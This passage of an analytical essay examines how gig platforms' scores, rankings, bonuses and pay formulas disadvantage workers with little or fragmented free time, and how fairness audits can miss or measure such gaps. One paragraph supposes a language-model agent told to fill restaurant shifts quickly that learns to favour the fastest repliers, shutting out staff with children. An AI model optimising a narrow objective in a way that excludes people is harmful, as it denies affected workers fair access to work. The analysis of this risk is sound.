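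Free time also has to come in long enough blocks. Taskrabbit's *How Do I Get More Tasks?* advises workers that they usually need three consecutive free hours to show up in searches. A father who is free from 9:30 to 11:30 and from 12:30 to 14:30 every weekday, with a child to fetch and feed in between, offers 20 hours a week, but customers will usually not see him. Someone who is free for only three hours on a Saturday can appear. The rule makes sense for assembling a wardrobe, but less so for a job that takes an hour. Interruptions slowed people down on Mechanical Turk, but on Taskrabbit they can keep a person from getting the work.

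Taskrabbit is more forgiving of missed work than Deliveroo was. It compares each worker's refusals and cancellations with the average for their city and does not mark down anyone at or below it. Everyone gets the same allowance for emergencies, whatever the cause, so someone with a chronic illness or a child who is often sick will use it up sooner.

Upwork, a marketplace for remote freelancers, relies on a rating that depends less on hours, the Job Success Score. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, it reflects client satisfaction and contract outcomes. Freelancers who score 90 per cent or more often get "Top Rated" status, and those below 79 per cent may struggle to win new projects. Clients see the score in search results, and Wang notes that it also affects where a freelancer appears in them.

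Even this score partly rewards availability. Upwork's *What factors affect my Job Success Score* lists clients who make payments over 90 days or more as raising the score, and a lack of long-term contracts as lowering it. A freelancer who takes only short jobs because she can't predict her health from month to month may do each one perfectly and still lack long-term clients. The score draws on periods of 6, 12 and 24 months, so a bad spell could affect it for much longer than on Taskrabbit.

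Several freelance marketplaces also measure how quickly or how often freelancers reply. Upwork's *How do I find responsive freelancers* describes a tag that shows clients how quickly a freelancer answers on average. The design marketplace 99designs displays the share of a designer's last fifty invitations that they answered within 24 hours, according to its *Availability Status and Responsiveness Score*. Malt includes the response rate in its search ranking.

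*Platformization of Inequality* (Munoz, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites research which found that childcare and housework often keep women from bidding for higher-paying online jobs, because these jobs tend to need a fast turnaround or long uninterrupted stretches of work. Here the client's deadline excludes women, and a ranking that favours fast repliers would add to their disadvantage.

### How one missed shift can become permanent

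A score based on past work has another problem, because the software also decides who gets the work that counts towards the next score. An invented example shows how large this effect can be.

Sara and Marco deliver food in a small district, and each works ten one-hour sessions a week. Six sessions a week are busy and pay €16. There are plenty of quiet ones, which pay €10. The company gives each rider a score, which is the average of two percentages from the week just ended:

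- reliability, the share of booked sessions that the rider attended
- participation, the share of the six busy sessions that the rider worked

The rider with the higher score books first. When their scores are equal, the two riders take three busy sessions each. In week 2, one rider, Sara, misses a busy session because her son falls ill.

| | Sara's busy sessions | Sara's reliability | Sara's participation | Sara's score | Marco's score | Sara's pay | Marco's pay |
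|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 75 | 75 | €118 | €118 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 90% | 33% | 62 | 75 | €102 | €118 |
| Week 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50 | 100 | €100 | €136 |
| Week 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50 | 100 | €100 | €136 |

Marco books first in week 3 and takes all six busy sessions. Sara attends every session she can get, so her reliability is perfect again. Her score is still lower than in the week she missed a shift. The absence cost her €16 at the time and €18 in every week after. She and Marco still work the same ten hours, but he earns €13.60 an hour and she earns €10.

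Sara cannot raise her score, because sessions she was unable to book count as if she had chosen not to work them. Her score would overtake Marco's only if he missed at least four of his six busy sessions in a single week.

Now suppose there are many such pairs, and that riders like Sara miss a session about twice a year and riders like Marco about once. In roughly two pairs out of three, the rider like Sara misses a session first and loses the busy sessions. Once one rider in every pair has lost them, riders like Sara average €112 a week and riders like Marco €124, a gap of about 10 per cent that results from one extra missed hour a year.

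Real systems are usually easier to escape than this. Prisco moved between Deliveroo's groups, and when he was in the middle group he could always find a session on Saturday and Sunday evenings. Madelli thought morning sessions, being fewer, were more likely to fill up than weekend evening sessions. A rider in the middle group could therefore still work at peak times and recover their score. Recovering was presumably much harder from the 17:00 group, where Prisco sometimes found nothing to book. How badly such a score locks people out depends on whether those who book first want all the best sessions.

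Completing tasks on Taskrabbit raises a worker's rank, and a higher rank brings more tasks. Taskrabbit presents this loop as an incentive. It also reassures workers that they can usually make up for a mistake by not repeating it, since results older than 30 days no longer count. That is true for workers who still get invitations, but someone returning from five weeks in hospital has no completed tasks from the past 30 days and needs invitations to get any.

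### Bonuses and status levels

A bonus for reaching a target works more simply. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024) draws on journalists' interviews with dozens of delivery riders and drivers in the Philippines. Lara, a rider for the delivery app GrabFood, made 22 deliveries the day before her interview. She earned 1,372 pesos for the deliveries, a 200-peso bonus for making a certain number of trips, and a 20-peso tip.

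The bonus raised Lara's earnings from about 62 pesos per delivery to 71. If the bonus started at 20 deliveries, a rider who worked just as fast but had to go home after 15 would have earned about 62 pesos per delivery, 13 per cent less than Lara.

Another rider, Melinda, had joined GrabFood because she had two children and wanted flexible hours. Riders who earned more than Manila's minimum wage, then 610 pesos a day, complained that they had to work 12 to 15 hours to do it. The app lets a mother log off whenever she needs to, but doing so when she is close to the target could lose her the bonus.

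Bonuses do have two advantages over scores. A rider who misses today's target starts tomorrow on equal terms with everyone else, whereas Sara's missed shift affected her bookings for weeks. The company also pays for bonuses itself, while priority booking rewards some riders by leaving others to choose from the remaining shifts.

Status levels fall between the two. Deliveroo's three booking times were in effect status levels, and Prisco's five lost points mattered so much because they dropped him below a boundary. A rider just above a boundary has a strong reason to work even with a fever, while one far below it has hardly any reason to try to reach it.

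Whether riders reach a target also depends on how many orders the software sends them, and they rarely know how it decides. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India, who found task allocation opaque and described it as favouring people who worked longer hours or had just joined. These are only impressions, because the workers could not see how the system allocated tasks. If the software does give more orders to those who stay online longest, they earn more from the extra orders and are also more likely to earn a trip bonus.

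### Models that learn to favour quick replies

A company can end up rewarding availability without deciding to. Suppose a repair service offers each job to one worker at a time, and each offer expires after five minutes. The company trains a model on last year's records to predict which offers will end in a completed job, and sends new jobs to the workers with the highest predicted completion rates. Some workers always have their phone at hand. Others often can't check theirs for half an hour, perhaps because they're driving, bathing a baby or working another job.

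| Last year's records | Quick repliers | Slow repliers |
|---|---|---|
| Offers sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted within five minutes | 900 | 600 |
| Completed | 855 | 570 |
| Completed, as a share of offers | 85.5% | 57% |
| Completed, as a share of accepted jobs | 95% | 95% |

The model learns that reply speed is an excellent predictor, and it ranks the quick repliers first. Its predictions are correct, but both groups are equally good at the work once they have accepted it, and a model trained to predict whether accepted jobs get done would have scored them the same. The slow repliers do badly because of the five-minute limit. The limit and the ranking are reasonable if a burst pipe is flooding the customer's kitchen, but if the job is for next Thursday, the company has created the problem itself by setting the limit.

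Long hours can become a predictor in the same way. A person online 50 hours a week is more likely to be free when a job comes up, so more of the offers they receive turn into completed jobs.

Airtasker's *How our offer ranking system works* describes a real system that resembles this one. On Airtasker, a marketplace for odd jobs, workers make offers and a machine-learning model ranks them for the customer, marking the highest as the "Top Offer". Airtasker trained the model on the offers that customers had chosen, and the model keeps learning from new choices. Its inputs include ratings, experience with the kind of task, and response rate. The developers included responsiveness as an input, but customers' choices determine how much it counts.

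Airtasker advises workers to try to answer messages within 30 minutes, which a nurse can't do while she is on the ward. She could meet the 24-hour standard at 99designs by answering after her shift.

According to Airtasker, Top Offers are about twice as likely to win the job. Part of that difference probably arises because the model picks offers that customers would have liked anyway. But if the label also influences customers, their choices enter the training data, and the next version of the model learns partly from the effects of the last one. A worker who narrowly misses the label today would then find it harder to get later. Engineers can measure the label's influence by hiding it from a random share of customers and comparing their choices with those of customers who see it.

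AI agents that manage people could produce the same result without training on past records. Suppose a restaurant manager tells a language-model agent to fill tonight's shift as fast as possible and lets it message the staff. The agent messages everyone at 16:00. A student accepts at 16:02, and a colleague who is collecting her children sees the message at 16:30, after the shift has been filled. If the agent keeps notes on who answered, messaging the student first next time would be a sensible way to fill the shift quickly. After a month, its notes may list the same three people.

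The manager never mentioned availability and may not realise that "as fast as possible" is an allocation objective. There may also be no score for anyone to inspect, only a one-sentence instruction and many messages. This is an inference from how such an agent would work, not an experimental result. The size of the effect would depend partly on how long the agent waits before giving the shift away.

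### Uber after the fixed formula

Software can also set the pay for each job. When Uber started in the United Kingdom, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it began to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both now vary with the place, the time, the likelihood that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

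*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the change using records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from 258 drivers, who had obtained them from Uber under data protection law.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before the change | Year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
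| Not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both rows leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Since pay for time on a job hardly fell, most of the decline came from longer waits. In most months since the start of 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next trip than driving passengers. Uber does not pay drivers for waiting, so having more drivers available than it needs costs the company nothing.

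Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company says, but its share of the median trip rose to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. Its share was largest on the most expensive fares.

Among 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 ended up with lower hourly pay and 21 with higher. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in hours worked or years of experience. On this evidence, Uber's new system does not pay more per hour to drivers who work longer hours.

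In the research, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. The software may have been rewarding their availability, but it is equally possible that these drivers were getting better offers and so had less reason to refuse them. Drivers in a workshop suspected that availability was being rewarded, and one said that after two refusals and a quiet spell he felt he had to accept the next trip whether it suited him or not.

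The study cannot show whether the change widened or narrowed the gap between women and men, because only about ten of the drivers (4 per cent) were women. The drivers were also volunteers who had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in pay the new system caused.

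Experience accounted for part of the pay gap among American Uber drivers, but its value can depend on the system staying the same. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict what a trip would pay. A model trained on trips from 2022 was useless for 2023, but one trained on 2023 worked well for 2024. Drivers' knowledge of which trips were worth taking apparently lost much of its value when the system changed, and they could then learn the new patterns. If so, the change may briefly have put all drivers on the same footing, until those who drove the most learned the new patterns first.

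### Measured gaps and inferred risks

Wang reports that Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries for a study published in 2026. Forty-three per cent faced "comprehensive control" by software, the study's term for a combination of surveillance, incentives to compete and little freedom over how they worked. The study used a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could easily reach instead of people chosen at random, so the figure can't be generalised to all platform workers. The survey also did not measure how a change in ranking affects income.

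Individual workers can't easily tell why they are getting less work. Wang points out that a freelancer who stops receiving invitations may have dropped in the ranking, but customers' tastes may also have changed, or demand may have fallen.

Munoz and colleagues cite a study in which female freelancers on online marketplaces asked for 74 per cent of the hourly rate men asked for. They also cite Hannák and colleagues, who found that workers' perceived gender and race were correlated with their position in search results, possibly because clients had given some groups worse reviews. Correcting biased reviews would not remove a gap caused by differences in reply speed, because the recorded reply times are accurate.

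Comparisons among workers can also miss people who never started the work. Kumar and Narayanan cite a 2024 survey of 5,000 Indian gig workers in which 85 per cent said they worked more than eight hours a day. Only 2.3 per cent of those surveyed were women, though long hours may not be the reason.

For Deliveroo, Taskrabbit, Upwork and Airtasker, the evidence is the platforms' documented rules, which imply that people with little or fragmented free time will tend to rank lower. Neither the Bologna order nor the companies' guidance gives earnings by sex, parenthood or disability, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its direction is also uncertain for some groups. Weekend evenings might suit a mother whose partner is home by eight, and on Uber the time of the week made little difference to the pay gap. Deliveroo could have partly answered this question by counting how many female and male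 riders were able to book at 11:00.

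## Why common fairness checks can miss the gap

One way to check a system like Deliveroo's for unfairness is to count how many women and men could book at 11:00. Companies and auditors also use several other checks, and these can give opposite results for the same payroll.

### Four checks on one payroll

Take groups A and B again, with an hours elasticity of 1.34. The formula pays the four kinds of worker as follows.

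| Weekly hours | Group | Weekly pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B | €242 | €12.11 |
| 30 | A | €417 | €13.91 |
| 40 | B | €613 | €15.33 |
| 50 | A | €827 | €16.54 |

Four common checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the software use data about group membership? | No, so it passes |
| Do people with equal hours get equal pay? | Yes, so it passes |
| Do the groups earn the same per hour? | No, B earns 8% less |
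| Do the groups earn the same in total? | No, B earns 31% less |

A stricter test for the use of group data is to change a person's group and see whether the result changes. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) describes test data for software that searches for job candidates, including pairs of profiles that differ only in gendered wording, such as pronouns and job titles. If the software ranks the two profiles differently, the wording must be the reason. According to the paper, the pairs do not cover indirect signals such as career gaps. The pay formula would pass this kind of test too, because two people with the same hours get the same pay whatever their pronouns.

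The check on equal hours cannot compare A and B, because nobody in A works the same hours as anybody in B. It would pass even if the employer halved B's pay. In real groups, some workers' hours overlap, so the check would detect a lower rate for one group. It would still miss the convexity, because the formula pays everyone with the same hours the same amount.

The last three checks differ in how large a pay difference they allow when hours differ. A comparison of total pay allows none. A comparison of hourly pay allows a proportional difference, so someone who works half the hours may earn half as much but no less. A comparison of people who work equal hours allows any pay difference between people who work different hours, however large.

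### Why holding hours fixed hides the gap

In this example, group membership affects pay only through hours. Statisticians call hours a mediator because they lie on the causal path from group membership to pay. Comparing only people with the same hours blocks that path and removes the effect under study. The comparison can still show whether the employer treats B's members worse than other people on the same schedule, but it can't show how much the rule lowers their pay.

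In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this kind of error included-variable bias, a term they take from Ian Ayres. Ayres's example is the Duke Power Company, which began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion in 1955. The rule shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Comparing only workers with the same schooling would have made the racial disparity look smaller, even though the diploma rule was itself in dispute.

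Jung and colleagues propose estimating how well each decision would serve the decision maker's real purpose and comparing people with the same estimate. When they applied this method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparity was substantially larger than in a conventional regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

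Their method works well for the earlier ranking, in which all 25 good routes went to the 50-hour workers. Comparing workers with equal hours shows no gap, but comparing equally fast workers shows that half of group A gets a good route and none of group B does.

Comparing people with equal output is less helpful for weekly pay. Everyone in the example produces the same amount per hour, so people with equal weekly output also work equal hours, and comparing them again hides the convexity. The employer would have to compare pay per unit of output.

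Experiments with identical profiles can have the same blind spot. In *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025), a study of online freelance marketplaces, clients were slightly more likely to select women than men when profiles were otherwise identical. But real profiles were not identical. Women in the United States had about 22 per cent fewer reviews than men, and women overall were 51 per cent more likely to receive a less than perfect rating. An experiment that gives both sexes the same reviews leaves out any disadvantage in collecting them. (In India women had about 24 per cent more reviews than men, so the disadvantage is not universal.)

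### What three definitions of fairness require

Demographic parity requires the result to be statistically independent of group membership. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives a definition that also covers numerical results such as pay, whose whole distribution must be the same in both groups. Weekly pay in the example fails this test, but it would also fail under linear pay, because B would still earn 25 per cent less. Equalising even the average weekly pay on the same budget would mean paying B €17.50 an hour and A €13.13 for the same work. If the employer applies demographic parity to hourly pay instead, linear pay passes and the convex formula fails.

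Conditional parity requires independence only among people who share certain legitimate attributes. If hours count as legitimate, the formula passes at any elasticity, even 10. The result therefore depends on which attributes are chosen, and *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) requires anyone who uses the definition to state them. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports that some scholars want courts to choose them, while others favour legal or technical experts. If the employer chooses, it can game the check, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns. It could keep adding attributes, such as reply speed and acceptance rate, until no gap remained.

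Comparing similar jobs can also reveal a gap that does not appear in the overall figures. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to shortlist job seekers for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting looked very different when the audit separated full-time from part-time jobs.

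| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because staff decided which vacancies to match them to. This seems too strong, since staff may have passed over women who had said they could not work full time, and the data don't record availability, skills or experience. The audit also could not separate the platform's effects from the staff's.

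Path-specific counterfactual fairness examines causes directly. An analyst diagrams how group membership influences a decision and marks the unacceptable paths. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains, the analyst then imagines changing a person's group along those paths only, leaving everything else as it was. The decision is fair if it stays the same on average.

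Suppose Vera belongs to group B and works 40 hours for €613, but as a member of A would have worked 50 hours for €827. A fairness check that rejects any effect of group on pay through hours would fail this pay formula, but it would also fail linear pay, under which she would earn €600 instead of €750. A check that allows this effect would pass even the steepest formula. *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning* warns against allowing an indirect effect like this without limiting its size. Its example is redlining, in which American lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods and so excluded people by race through their address.

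The analyst can limit the influence of hours by splitting the path from group membership to pay. Weekly pay is hours multiplied by an hourly rate, so the test can allow group membership to affect Vera's paid hours but not her rate. At the rate of a 50-hour worker, €16.54, her 40 hours would earn her €662. The convex formula fails the test because it pays her €48 less than that, while linear pay passes.

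Nobody can observe how long Vera would have worked as a member of A. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows that an unobserved cause can make the effect along a path impossible to calculate. Jung and colleagues add that it may be impossible even to rigorously define the causal effect of a trait such as race or sex. Comparing the groups' hourly pay is cruder, but it requires only payroll records and each worker's group.

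### Deleting hours from the data

A company might try to solve the problem by removing hours from its software. This achieves nothing if another variable carries the same information. Suppose everyone in the example completes two jobs an hour. If the company replaces hours in the formula with half the number of completed jobs, every worker's pay stays the same.

Reply speed and acceptance rate are less exact substitutes for hours, but software can combine them. If three measures each have a correlation of 0.7 with hours and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.86. The errors are probably related, since someone who is ill replies late and refuses work, so the actual correlation would be somewhat lower.

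Badges and status levels carry similar information to working hours. In *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work*, Kim, Sawyer and Dunn (2025) followed 105 Upwork freelancers for up to five years. One mother lost her "Top Rated" status after a break from work and did not know whether the break was the reason. Another, who had worked only an hour or two a week while pregnant, wished for a grace period so that she would not lose the status by taking parental leave. Men more often used the site's availability badge to attract clients. These interviews suggest how a ranking could favour constant availability without using hours, though they do not measure lost income.

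Leaving hours out of a model can help when the model predicts the wrong thing. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that in simple linear models it is better to leave out a variable if, with the other variables held fixed, it predicts a higher value of the recorded target but a lower value of the real one, or the reverse. For example, two couriers each made 60 deliveries last week, one in 20 hours and the other in 30. The 20-hour courier is probably faster, but a model that predicts next week's total may still favour the 30-hour courier, because people's hours tend to be steadier than their speed. If the company wants a fast courier for one parcel, it will do better without hours in that model. It would do better still using deliveries per hour, which it needs the hours to calculate.

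Deleting group data creates a similar problem for auditors. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) notes that a company that doesn't know people's protected characteristics is less able to detect discrimination. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) used Chicago trip records that contained no driver profiles, so it could not compare women's pay with men's. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of the records lacked the candidate's gender. An employer can withhold such data from the software that sets pay and still use it to check the results.

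### A wrong target and a steep reward

A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that scored patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost.

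The cost predictions were accurate, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. So Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

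Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on different targets, again leaving out race. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Replacing hours with a better target, even a perfect measure of output, would not close the hourly pay gap between groups A and B. Output is proportional to hours in the example, so if the employer keeps the exponent of 1.34, B still earns 8 per cent less per hour. Conversely, a less steep reward would not have corrected the health score, because Black patients would still have ranked below equally sick White patients.

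An auditor with access to a system can distinguish these problems by changing the target and the reward separately. If the gap shrinks when only the target changes, the target was the problem. If it shrinks when the only change is to make pay linear, the reward was too steep. Some systems will have both problems. The health system's reward was also steep, because automatic enrolment began only at the 97th percentile.

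### Whether to compare people with equal hours

A good argument for taking hours into account is that employers should pay people for the work they do. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the example that working hours could legitimately explain a difference in monthly salary between women and men. The survey describes a method that subtracts the explained part of a gap and treats the rest as discrimination. Members of A earn an average of €194 a week more than members of B, and hours explain all of that difference, so the method would find no discrimination.

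But the argument supports only proportional pay. Under linear pay the difference would be €150, and the other €44 comes from the exponent. In this example, a 20-hour worker does 40 per cent as much work as a 50-hour worker but gets 29 per cent of the pay. To justify that as payment for work done, the employer would have to show that people on 50 hours produce 37 per cent more per hour than people on 20. If it measured output and found an elasticity of 1.1, higher productivity would justify an hourly pay gap of just under 3 per cent between the groups, not 8.

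An employer might reply that nobody will work 50 hours without a premium. That may be true, but it is an argument about recruitment, and the employer would need to support it by showing how many people turn down long weeks at the ordinary rate.

Jung and colleagues describe a compromise by Ayres: including a doubtful variable but capping its influence at a justifiable level. They object that such a cap is hard to choose and defend. For hours, an elasticity of 1 is an obvious starting point, and an employer with data on output can argue for a higher one.

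Even this compromise assumes that people chose their hours, and Deliveroo's riders could not choose freely if they had to book last. If a company pays every rider €10 an hour but lets some book 40 hours and leaves others with two, it passes both a comparison of riders who worked the same hours and a comparison of hourly pay, and the difference appears only in total pay. When software decides how much work people get, an auditor needs to compare people who offered the same hours, and the company has to record those offers because payroll does not include them.

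## Changing the objective and the work to reduce the gap

A company that finds a gap in hourly pay among its workers needs to know what their availability is worth before deciding what to change. Customers may need somebody at a certain time, or they may need one particular person. They may also not care about either, and the company may reward long hours only because hours are easy to count.

### What one more hour is worth

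Suppose two couriers want the same open shift. Luis has already worked 40 hours this week and a colleague has worked 20. The company can compare what each would add:

- value of continuity = extra output if Luis works the hour − extra output if the colleague works the same hour

The value of continuity is about zero for couriers, because either courier would deliver the orders that come in. A lawyer might do €100 worth of work in one more hour on a case, while a colleague who first had to spend 12 minutes reading the file would do €80 worth. Continuity is then worth €20, and the firm can justify paying up to €20 extra for an hour that it would otherwise have to hand over. To justify a higher rate for the lawyer's whole week, the firm would have to show that handovers make the other hours less valuable too.

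An evening hour may still be worth more to the company than a daytime hour. Since the company gains the same orders whoever rides, that extra value justifies higher pay for evening work, but not giving evening riders first pick of the daytime work.

Past records are a poor guide to the value of continuity because people who work long hours may have more experience and may have had the busiest shifts. A better method is to choose at random whenever two people want the same shift, then compare deliveries, delays and complaints. But if deliveries per hour have a standard deviation of 1, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 hours in each group, by the usual rule of thumb (16 × (1 ÷ 0.1)²). A large platform collects that many hours in a day, but a single restaurant might need years.

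The same approach works for reply speed. The repair service whose offers expire after five minutes could leave a random share of its non-urgent jobs open for an hour. If customers cancel these jobs no more often than other non-urgent jobs, the quick replies did not benefit customers.

### Linear and capped pay

If continuity has no value, the simplest remedy is to set the hours elasticity β to 1. A milder remedy is to let the hourly rate rise with hours up to a threshold and then hold it constant. The table applies both remedies to groups A and B.

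| Pay rule | B's hourly pay as a share of A's | B's total pay as a share of A's | Average weekly cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, β = 1.34 | 92% | 69% | €525 |
| Convex up to 40 hours, constant rate above | 96% | 72% | €525 |
| Linear, €15.00 an hour | 100% | 75% | €525 |
| Linear, €16.54 an hour | 100% | 75% | €579 |

Linear pay closes the hourly gap but leaves B with 75 per cent of A's total pay, because its members still work fewer hours.

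On the same budget, switching from β = 1.34 to linear pay lowers weekly pay by €77 for the 50-hour workers and €13 for the 40-hour workers, and raises it by €33 for the 30-hour workers and €58 for the 20-hour workers. Some people work 50 hours because they need the money, and they have a fair complaint, particularly if they took on rent or debts while the premium was in place. The company can protect them by paying everyone the 50-hour rate of €16.54 an hour, which raises its payroll by 10 per cent. The 50-hour workers may also cut their hours once the premium is gone. If continuity has no value, other people, including members of B who want more work, can fill those hours without loss of output.

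A company can also cap the hours that count toward a ranking. Suppose 100 workers compete for 25 good routes, and ranking them by hours gives all 25 to group A. If only the first 30 hours count, 75 workers tie for first place, 50 from group A and 25 from group B. A random draw among them would give group A about 17 routes and group B about 8.

Linear pay does not guarantee equal results. Uber's near-linear pay left an hourly gap of 7 per cent. Better pay on equal terms can also widen the gap in total earnings if some people can add more hours than others. In February 2024 Lyft began to guarantee its drivers at least 70 per cent of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and to show them how it divided each fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied the change with data on about 47 million rides in and around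 Los Angeles. Drivers worked between 8.6 and 33.3 per cent more hours, depending on the estimation method, and earned more per hour. But the increase in hours was 26 per cent greater for full-time drivers than for part-time ones.

### Paying for the slot

A company that needs people at certain times can put those times into its objective directly:

- value of a roster = the sum, over all time slots, of the slot's value × the share of its places that are filled

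Nobody's weekly total appears in this formula, so an hour from Dana counts as much as the same hour from Luis.

*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a roster of this kind, which the Water Purification Office in Suita, Japan, has used since May 2026. The program must schedule at least six people for every ordinary weekday and exactly six for every weekend day and holiday, including at least one manager. Regular staff normally work five days a week, contract staff four and part-timers three. On an ordinary weekday, a part-timer counts toward the six just as a full-timer does. The office estimates that preparing a monthly roster now takes two to three hours, down from 12 to 18.

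Part-timers in Suita never work weekends or public holidays, so their colleagues have to. The program spreads these shifts by letting regular and contract staff differ by at most one weekend or holiday day off over the planning period. If it can't satisfy every rule, it tries to draft a roster that keeps the six people but leaves some staff short of their weekly days off. In a test with altered meeting dates, staff were short five days off in total. Somebody then has to decide whether six people are necessary on those days.

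Slots that nobody wants may need extra pay. The €4.50 evening supplement would keep Luis at €840 a week and cost the company €90. He delivers 50 orders in those evenings, so a charge of €1.80 per evening order would cover it. If A's 50-hour workers each ride ten evening hours at this supplement, nobody else rides in the evening, and pay is otherwise linear, B earns 96 per cent of A's hourly pay and 72 per cent of its total pay. This restores some of the gap, but B's members earn as much as before for their daytime hours, and any of them who can work an evening will get the supplement.

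Companies can also fill slots by changing what they show workers. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment with a recommender that gives more prominence to jobs that still lack staff. A Japanese platform for one-off shifts introduced it in Aomori prefecture, using neighbouring Iwate as a comparison, and completed matches rose. Because the experiment compared only two prefectures, some other change in Aomori could account for part of the rise.

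### Paying for standby

Sometimes an employer needs people who may turn out to have nothing to do. A standby fee pays for that time directly, whereas an availability score repays it later with better work:

- pay = hourly rate × hours worked + standby fee × hours on call

Suppose A's 50-hour workers also spend ten hours a week on call for €5 an hour. B's total pay is then 72 per cent of A's. B earns 4 per cent less per hour than A if on-call time isn't counted as working time, and 8 per cent more if it is.

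The details of such a fee matter to people with short shifts. *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024) models a fee for drivers who are waiting for a passenger. In one version, the platform must offer a daily block of hours, such as eight, over which the fees total at least a set amount. A driver who can stay for only three of those hours is not guaranteed three-eighths of that amount. A minimum for each hour would avoid this.

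New York City has required something similar for food delivery. Its minimum pay rate covers the time when couriers are connected and can accept an offer, which the city's *Restaurant Delivery App Data Q2 2024* counts as on-call hours. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*, average hourly earnings including tips have risen from $10.48 to $27.32 since December 2023, while weekly orders have grown by 700,000. These figures include no comparison city and leave out anyone who can no longer log in.

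This omission is serious because a company that pays for waiting has a reason to limit how many people wait. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Uber and DoorDash support, claims that the rule locked out more than 42,000 workers (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). Worker groups reject the companies' argument that the rule forced the lockouts. Whoever is right, the companies had to choose whom to admit. Streetsblog USA (2024) found from conversations with couriers that those who could schedule hours were full-timers with a record of fast deliveries and accepted orders. If that was typical, the companies were now rewarding availability with permission to work instead of pay. A payroll check would miss this, because couriers who can't log in have no hourly pay to compare.

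Seattle instead sets a minimum for each task of $5, or 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile if that is more. Base pay per task doubled after the rule took effect in January 2024, though tips fell, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*. *Delivering Higher Pay* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) found that drivers also spent more unpaid time waiting between tasks. The evidence fits a model in which higher pay attracts drivers until expected earnings return to their earlier level. For example, a driver who went from three $5 tasks an hour to one and a half $10 tasks would still earn $15 an hour.

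A minimum pay rule may do little for hourly earnings if it leaves waiting time unpaid. If the rule covers waiting time, the platform needs a fair way to decide who can log in, such as a lottery or a modest number of guaranteed hours for everyone.

### Attendance within declared hours

A company that needs people to keep their promises can score them on those promises alone:

- attendance = sessions attended ÷ (sessions booked within declared hours − excused absences)

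Sara, the rider whose son fell ill, attended nine of her ten sessions that week. If the company excuses the absence, her attendance counts as nine out of nine. If it also stops counting busy sessions she had no chance to book, she and Marco are level again the following week, and she loses only the €16 for the missed session. In the two-group example, everyone who keeps to their declared hours gets the same score, so a draw would give each group half of the 25 good routes on average. The company absorbs excused absences, either by leaving sessions unfilled or by paying standby fees for a replacement.

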